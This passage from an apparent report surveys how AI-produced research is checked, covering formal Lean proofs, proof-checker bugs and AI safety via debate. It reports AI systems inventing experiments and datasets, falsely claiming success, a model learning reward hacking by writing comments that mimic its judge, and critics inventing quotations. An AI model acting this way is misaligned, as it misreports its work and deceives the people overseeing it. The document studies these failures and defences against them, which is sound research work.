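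*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a more worrying error in a system that extends existing papers. In several cases, the system's papers reported additional experiments that never took place, even though the writing agent had explicit instructions not to do this. Some papers also drew conclusions from figures that did not support them. The invented experiments usually appeared in secondary analyses rather than in the main results, where a reviewer would look first. The developers warn that human reviewers might easily miss them.

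A reader of the finished paper would need luck or considerable expertise to spot an invented experiment, but someone with the system's logs could just look for the run. The logs help less with a misread figure, because a checker has to look at the figure and understand what it shows.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) makes a stronger case for releasing the whole record. It examines two AI scientist systems and finds that both occasionally made up synthetic datasets or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in their papers. Such choices can make a method look better than it is. Neither system looked at the test data in advance, which would have been a serious form of cheating. Access to the generated code made flaws easier to detect, especially when the program did not do what the paper described. The study therefore recommends that journals and conferences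 require the code and logs for AI-written papers and audit them. AI systems built to search papers for errors might do some of this auditing.

The clearest numbers come from tasks in which a program can check the answer. Lange and colleagues measured how much flawed tasks had inflated their average speed-up, and CryptanalysisBench found that Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely claimed success in most of its runs. Neither figure is much evidence about papers on biology or mathematics, where claims are harder to grade. To estimate how often those claims are overstated, researchers would have to draw papers at random, compare each claim with the code and logs, and ask specialists about novelty. For a finding like ART, they might also have to wait years for the laboratory work.

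## Computer-checked proofs: the classification of finite simple groups

Software can check a mathematical proof step by step, which rules out invented experiments and misread figures. The largest proof checked this way is a version of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom Math released on 26 October 2026. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code.

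A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to make another in the collection and each has an inverse. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group: 18 infinite families and 26 others, called sporadic groups, that fit no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

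The human proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but it had a gap that took another 1,221 pages to fill in 2004. The mathematicians who worked on the proof had to rely heavily on one another's results, and Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as part of the theorem's history. In a Lean forum discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise the proof and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

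### A false step from 1986

The agents had to translate the published arguments into Lean, which exposed many errors. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces it to a proof that Walter published in 1986. Walter asserted that a collection of groups was closed under an operation the proof relied on, but the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. It has only 58,800 elements, so a computer could have tested the assertion on it decades ago if anyone had doubted the assertion. Lean requires a proof of every assertion, including those that nobody doubts.

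Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, and used a theory Solomon developed in 1976 to prove a new result that closes the gap. Cook (2026) concludes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for 40 years without harm.

### What the software checks

An author who uses Lean writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The rules are the same however long the proof is and whether a person or a model wrote it. Readers who trust the kernel don't have to trust the author or read the proof, but they do have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.

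Reading the theorem takes more care than it may seem. Suppose an author wants to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A correct formal version is:

For every number N, there is a prime p with p > N.

An author who swaps the two halves gets:

For every prime p, there is a number N with p > N.

The second version is true, because every prime is larger than 1, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. But it would still be true if 2 were the only prime, so proving it doesn't show how many primes there are.

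A misstatement that makes a theorem false is less dangerous than one that makes it too weak, because a theorem that is too weak can still be proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the first kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. An author who forgets that Lean's natural numbers include zero might write a version that allows a = b = c = 0, which is a solution. That version is false, so nobody will be able to prove it, and the author will eventually notice the mistake.

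Readers should also check which axioms a proof uses, which Lean can list with a single command. Most Lean proofs depend on three standard axioms, but authors can add their own. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated the classification in Lean without proving it, and added an axiom from which any statement can be proved so that he could leave out the proofs. He did this openly and for a good reason, but anyone who kept that axiom could prove either the classification or its negation in one line.

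### Definitions of 26 groups, or one line

The amount that readers have to examine depends very little on the length of the proof.

| Theorem | Lines of Lean | What readers still have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One line, in terms that Lean's main community library defines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
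| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's proof | 73,000 | Definitions of circuits, their size and the two classes |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI's proof | 440,000 | The same definitions, written separately |

For the classification, readers need to examine only about one line in 7,700, but as of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

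That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. If a wrong definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the agents could not have proved it. But if a definition accidentally let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and easier to prove. One safeguard would be to prove known facts about the groups as defined, for example that the Monster group has the right number of elements. The forum participant who suggested the challenge expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define but much harder to prove anything about.

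Fermat's Last Theorem leaves much less room for such mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in August 2026. People wrote only the one-line goal and occasionally suggested priorities. A program called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a short reference file. The proof also yields the version of the theorem stated in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

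The agents' own definitions of more advanced objects can't weaken the final theorem, because they don't appear in its statement. But they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a warning from Claude that the results named after Ribet, Wiles and Mazur are restricted versions, and that nobody should cite them as the general theorems.

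The agents wrote some false statements along the way. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. A mistake like this can waste days of work, but it can't get into the finished proof, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false lemma.

The team still had to check how the parts fitted together. Its platform had tested each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the results it depended on were true. Two false theorems that each relied on the other could pass this test. The team therefore rebuilt the whole proof as a single project and checked it with both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker.

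### VP ≠ VNP and a weaker theorem than announced

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one less than four hours later. The theorem concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a formula. The determinant of a square table of numbers takes relatively few. The permanent adds up the same products, some of which the determinant subtracts. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method could compute the permanent with a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

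Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic's repository noted at release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. This hardly matters for the individual steps, because Lean had checked them. But 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one in the paper. For example, if the formal definition of a circuit didn't allow intermediate results to be reused, the theorem would cover only a less powerful kind of circuit.

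Anthropic's theorem covers every number system that mathematicians call a field. In some fields, 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. The proof has to use a different formula for those fields. An author who overlooked this would have written a false statement about the permanent, and would have discovered the error when trying to prove it.

With two formal versions, readers can compare the definitions by trying to prove that both definitions of VP include the same formulas. If they do, any error in the definition would have to be one that both companies made. Proving in Lean that the two theorems are equivalent would not be a useful test, because any two proved theorems are equivalent.

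The formal theorem is sometimes weaker than the announced one. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one. A mechanical check could not have made this comparison, because the printed theorem is in English.

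Buzzard found the same problem in a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released that month. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary of that conjecture.

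### Errors in the checker

Lean has bugs too, and AI systems have helped people find them. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

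According to the Lean (2026) release notes, a proof could exploit this bug even when readers used comparator. The second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against someone trying to fool both checkers.

Another false proof was easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a proof a few lines long that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled program that carries it out. The kernel was not at fault, and the proof's list of axioms included an extra one showing that it relied on the compiler.

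An honest author is very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. But a model that keeps changing its proof until Lean accepts it could find one, much as Sakana's system found the fault in its timing code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* wagers that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

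### The price of a formal proof

The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens. The AES project used about one billion, which cost roughly $100,000. At the same rate, the Fermat proof would have cost around $600,000, though this is only a rough estimate because the projects used different models. Smaller proofs can cost far less. Using three personal subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

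The human work is harder to estimate. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. Readers may also need a powerful computer to check a proof of this kind. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. A clean build on a machine of that size takes nearly six hours. A later upgrade of Lean and its library also broke 5,672 of the proof's files so badly that each needed its own repair.

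These costs look reasonable next to those of expert review. In 1908, a prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in the first year, and people had to find the errors. If the organisers could have required Lean proofs, they would have needed only a computer and one correct Lean statement of the theorem to check them.

### What a proof could settle about an attack

Nasr and Carlini want cryptographers to have the same advantage. They call for formal versions of attack techniques, so that software could check an attack too large to run. They expect research on verifiable topics to progress much faster than other research, and think it important to find ways to verify results that nobody can verify now.

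A formal version of their seven-round AES claim would define the cipher, the attacker's procedure and a rule for counting work. The theorem would then be roughly that, if wrong guesses produce data that look random, the procedure finds the key at least 63% of the time and makes at most a stated number of table lookups.

Lean could check the reasoning from the condition to the conclusion, but nobody knows how to prove the condition for AES, so the theorem would have to assume it. If the condition were false, the theorem could still be true but as useless as the one about primes. MATZOV's formula followed from its independence assumption, so Lean would probably have accepted a formal proof of the formula under that assumption.

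The counting rule is a choice, so no theorem can show that it is the right one. Lean could correctly confirm one total under Nasr and Carlini's rule and a different total under another. They say their rule understates an attack's work in one way, because it doesn't count mixing the bytes, and overstates it in another, because a processor can do sixteen lookups with one instruction. In their timings of the new attack's main loop, each counted lookup took about 1.6 processor cycles.

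A formal proof would have exposed some of the errors in earlier claims, but not others.

| Earlier error | Would a formal proof have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| An AES attack counted at 2^106.88 instead of 2^113 | Yes, under a fixed counting rule |
| KINDI's false lemma about ciphertexts | Yes, because a false lemma has no proof |
| The AES fingerprint byte that added almost nothing | Yes, if the theorem covered the bytes the attack stores |
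| MATZOV's independence assumption | No, it would have been a hypothesis |
| mixFeed's assumption that bad keys are rare | No, it would also have been a hypothesis |
| Old Erdős proofs announced as new | No, Lean doesn't check who proved a theorem first |

Formalisation would still help with the assumptions it can't prove, because authors would have to state each one exactly. Missing hypotheses were among the errors Axiom's agents found in the classification. With a complete list of hypotheses for an attack paper, testers would know what to measure, and the authors might notice one they had not realised they were using.

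Of the recent attacks, the HAWK attack is probably the best candidate for a formal proof, because its main theorem uses no heuristic assumptions. A Lean version would check the argument that replaced Ducas's lemma, but the estimated number of logic gates would still depend on a model of sieving.

### Search tools that return only valid attacks

Cryptographers already have software that provides a narrower guarantee. *Simplified Meet-in-the-middle Preimage Attacks on AES-based Hashing* (Degré, Derbez and Schrottenloher, 2025) describes a tool that searches for attacks on hash functions built from AES-like rounds. A preimage attack finds an input that produces a given hash. The researchers express the rules of a meet-in-the-middle attack as linear constraints, some on whole numbers, and a standard solver looks for the best solution.

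Degré and colleagues designed the constraints so that every attack the solver finds is valid. The tool recovered known attacks on hashing that uses AES itself and on the hash function Whirlpool. It also found new attacks that need less memory. Derbez also co-wrote the 2013 attack that Mythos improved, so people who know these attacks well are already automating part of the checking.

The guarantee depends on whether the constraints describe the attacks correctly, and someone has to check that by reading the argument for the constraints. This is still worth the effort, because one careful reading covers every attack the tool finds. A proof assistant could also check the argument if someone formalised it.

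The tool can only find attacks that its constraints can express. Such models usually track which bytes the attacker can compute and treat the cipher's byte table as a black box. The Möbius Bridge depends on the algebraic formula behind that table, so someone would have to add the formula to the model before it could find or confirm an attack like the one on seven-round AES.

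## Debate: having AI systems argue before a weaker judge

A proof assistant can check only what somebody has written in a formal language, and most research claims rest at least partly on ordinary argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to judge such arguments. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems to win, so each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

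The proposal depends on one assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a hypothesis to test.

A debate can be much shorter than the full argument because it follows a single line of objections. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins, and the judge doesn't have to compare the two destinations in other respects.

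Debate can quickly narrow a disagreement about a long calculation. Suppose one AI, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and how many are in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two halves add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, so the opposing AI, Bob, names it and Alice splits it again. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

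### Debating the AES cost formula

The cost of the attack on seven-round AES makes a shorter example. Suppose Alice defends the lowest total that Nasr and Carlini give, and Bob says it is 256 times too low. Alice writes the total as

2^88 × 395 / 160 ≈ 2^89.3

where 2^88 is the number of iterations, 395 is the number of table lookups in each, and 160 is the number of lookups in one AES encryption. The judge can check the arithmetic with a calculator, so Bob has to dispute one of the three numbers.

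Bob accepts 395 and 160 but says there are 2^96 iterations. Alice breaks her count of 2^88 into the product of 2^72 pairs of messages, 2^8 combinations of key bytes at the top of the cipher and 2^8 at the bottom. Bob accepts these too, but says she has left out the 256 values of the ninth key byte. Alice replies that the attack doesn't need to try them, because the fingerprint is the same whatever that byte is.

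The judge can now ignore the rest of the paper. Bob has to produce a case where the fingerprints don't match, and the judge runs a short program on 255 bytes to check it. Alice has to word her claim carefully, because the fingerprints disagree in the one case in 256 where the hidden byte s is zero. Bob loses if she said that they match in 255 cases out of 256, but if she said that they always match, he wins by citing an exception that hardly affects how much work the attack takes.

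Bob could have disputed the 160 instead. Seven rounds of AES use only 112 lookups, and dividing by 112 gives 2^89.8. Both figures are correct but use different units, so the judge needs a rule for choosing the unit.

Bob's best objection is that the formula leaves out the work of sorting 2^105 messages, which is equivalent to at least 2^97.7 encryptions. He could never raise this if the rules let him dispute only what Alice wrote down. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the same problem in debates between people, where a dishonest debater could make a series of true statements that together gave a false impression. They added a question to every round about which answer the statements so far support. With that rule, Bob could accept all three of Alice's numbers and still argue that 2^89.3 is not the attack's total work.

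### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick calculations can use a debate to settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if answering it would take the computer an enormous amount of time. But the result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

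With such debaters, the judge could check a full run of the AES attack. Alice would state the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, Bob would say which half contained an error, and after about 90 rounds they would be arguing about a single encryption. Real debaters can't do this, because Alice would have to run half the attack to know what the memory contained.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest form of its protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest debater can always win with little more work than the task itself takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same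 however long the argument is.

The theorem requires an argument made of steps that a patient person could check, and Alice must be able to write down all of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out this way can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own calculation was short. The theorem also requires the debaters to predict accurately how people would judge each step.

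When people disagree with one another, efficient debate also requires that small changes in individual judgements can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice might say that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the result with Alice's figure. In the proof, a number K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in individual judgements, and the number of human answers needed grows with K².

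A fixed number of answers can still be huge. When K is 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different ones, but the theorem does not show that a handful of human judgements would be enough in practice.

Part of the AES claim would meet these conditions, since a specialist can check the algebra behind the fingerprint line by line. The assumption that wrong key guesses produce random-looking data would not meet them, because nobody has a step-by-step argument for it that Alice could write down.

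### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more general difficulty when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a challenge number that nobody has publicly factored. The same example would have worked with RSA-896 until September 2026. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-896 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these statements are true. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows one statement is false, but he can't tell which one without information about the factors. If he guesses, Alice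 divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones. After about 135 rounds, the judge checks a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and Alice appears to be right. Now that Weis has published the factors, Bob could win every round.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried about debates on physics questions, such as how a melting iceberg or a ball on a string behaves, where they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater assumes a relevant-sounding sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true, then repeats the step. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support any conclusion.

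Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, each had about 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 74%. A dishonest critic can therefore say "there must be a mistake somewhere" about a correct argument, which may be all an honest critic can say about a false one.

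A flaw can be hard to find even when nobody is hiding it. In the classification of finite simple groups, Walter's false step of 1986 was somewhere in about 15,000 pages, and a reader who opened pages at random would have had to read about half of them for an even chance of reaching it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw. That requires the argument to be short enough, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong.

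### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they continue with that part. In the last round, human judgement decides. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was, but only if she was right about the direction.

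In the RSA-896 example, Bob would give each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick one of the nine true statements, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten smaller ones, he will be off by about one point. She earns almost nothing this way. Bob's probabilities also imply that one of the statements is false, and therefore that her original claim is false. Alice can win a lot only if she knows something Bob doesn't.

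Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice on average using computing power comparable to hers. The two are only loosely comparable, because the bound on Bob's computing power grows exponentially with the number of parts in the argument. For ten parts, it contains a factor of about a billion, so the method is meant for arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

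The other half of the theorem, that an honest Alice wins, needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose an argument concludes that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 30 of its parts to be true, ρ is 30, and a 1% chance of error in each part can give a 30% chance of error in the conclusion.

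Without this condition, Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting every part slightly. But the condition also means that the protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. In the terms used for the AES tests, the method gives up some completeness to keep soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true claim the safer mistake, and think people should distrust any conclusion that depends delicately on many vague judgements.

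This makes the protocol a poor fit for the AES attack. One wrong factor in the cost formula makes the total wrong, and one fingerprint byte that carried almost no information would have removed most of the attack's advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Lean proofs would suit the algebra behind the fingerprint. Prover-estimator debate suits the rest of the attack less well, because the evidence that the fingerprint rejects wrong guesses comes from a few kinds of measurement, and a mistake in one of them could make that conclusion wrong.

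The main theorem was wrong at first. An early preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the proof failed. Three of the paper's present authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition. The main 2023 theorem about uncertain judgements had a Lean proof, which would have exposed this kind of mistake.

### When Bob can object to the argument's shape

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). After Alice divides up her claim, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part to dispute.

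Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a question support her. If in fact no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him object to that claim without checking any.

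The savings grow when claims have several layers. With 99 parts at each of three layers, a complete check would cover about 970,000 items. If ρ is 4, Bob catches a lie in about one of every 64 (4³) debates, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost always expose it. The guarantee holds for each claim, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Bob's best strategy also no longer depends on how Alice lies, which should make training easier.

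Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions, so further progress would have to use some known pattern in how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead seeks savings by replacing the two debaters with a single prover whom the judge questions. According to Li and colleagues, that approach also needs either a computation that tolerates a small share of wrong answers or judgements with a particular algebraic structure.

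### From hidden texts to visible problems

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge program, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them, a protection that real debates often lack.

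Later researchers mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. They usually assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies from 2023 and 2024, all of which found that judges were more accurate with debate. This setup gives debate an advantage, though, because an adviser who has to defend a false answer half the time is little help to the judge.

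Debate's benefit also depended on whether the judge could see the evidence. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate worked best when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. When Kenton and colleagues tested language models in 2024 on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, the advantage over consultancy was smaller. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A reader of the AES paper, like the judge in the mathematics, coding and logic tests, can see the whole argument but lacks the skill to judge it.

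Elasky and colleagues used visible problems and a fairer form of consultancy, in which the adviser defends an answer it produced itself. For debate, they added a critic that could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. They scored judges out of 100 on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, weighting both equally.

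| Task | Debater (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

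Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as evidence in itself. The experiment can't show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more, because there were only five pairs and both fell short in the same two.

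Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique would have done about as well at lower cost. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debaters need many rounds to narrow down a dispute, but these problems may have been short enough for a critic to identify the error immediately.

### People as judges

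Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each in three turns of up to 100 words.

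The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues describe the first change as a substantial improvement. It is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. For a group of that size, 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 68%, so these judges may have done no better than chance. Because the group started below 50%, random guessing after the debate would have produced about half of the gain.

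Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no improvement. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judges.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to use an AI judge would have to test that particular model, because success with one model is little evidence of success with another.

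### Training systems to debate

All these experiments used models without further training, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary set-up, the judge reads a solution and decides whether to reward it. In the debate set-up, a second copy of the trained model criticises the solution first. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

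Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to fool the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written to look like the judge's own. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
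|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak with debate. Someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall, so a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse is more useful than its peak accuracy alone suggests.

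In early trials without a length limit, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and think that critics would exploit the judge by default without a restriction of this kind. A 150-word limit would seriously handicap a critic who had to explain a subtle statistical flaw in a long cryptography paper.

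Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers and rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. It learned slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. Knowing that a solution is wrong and convincing a weaker judge of it are evidently different skills. Wells and colleagues ran similar training in 2026 and found that solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems before training, and think this led them to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason.

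### A growing gap between judge and debaters

To work for future systems, debate must remain effective as the debaters pull further ahead of the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess. Elasky and colleagues report that, of the paper's four games, debate gave the overseer the best chance of winning at a given rating gap. Another of the games involved finding hidden faults in code. They also report that the overseer's chances fell in all four games as the gap grew.

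The same study considers bridging a large gap in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The chances of success multiply, so five stages that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. Adding a stage makes each gap smaller but creates another chance of failure, and the best number of stages depends on how quickly oversight gets harder.

Kenton and colleagues widened the gap directly by preventing the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The trained model then fooled the judge sooner, and critics often won by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to the level of the normal judge with no reply. This is the best evidence so far that extra rounds can help a weak judge. Elasky and colleagues found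 no benefit from extra rounds, perhaps because they didn't train their debaters.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge. This is compatible with the finding that a larger capability gap makes oversight harder, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has nothing to add, while one who is far ahead can mislead the judge as easily as help. Debate may work best somewhere in between, but nobody has identified that range for research claims. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, so a person judging a much more capable system might fail in different ways.

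### No test yet on claims that were costly to establish

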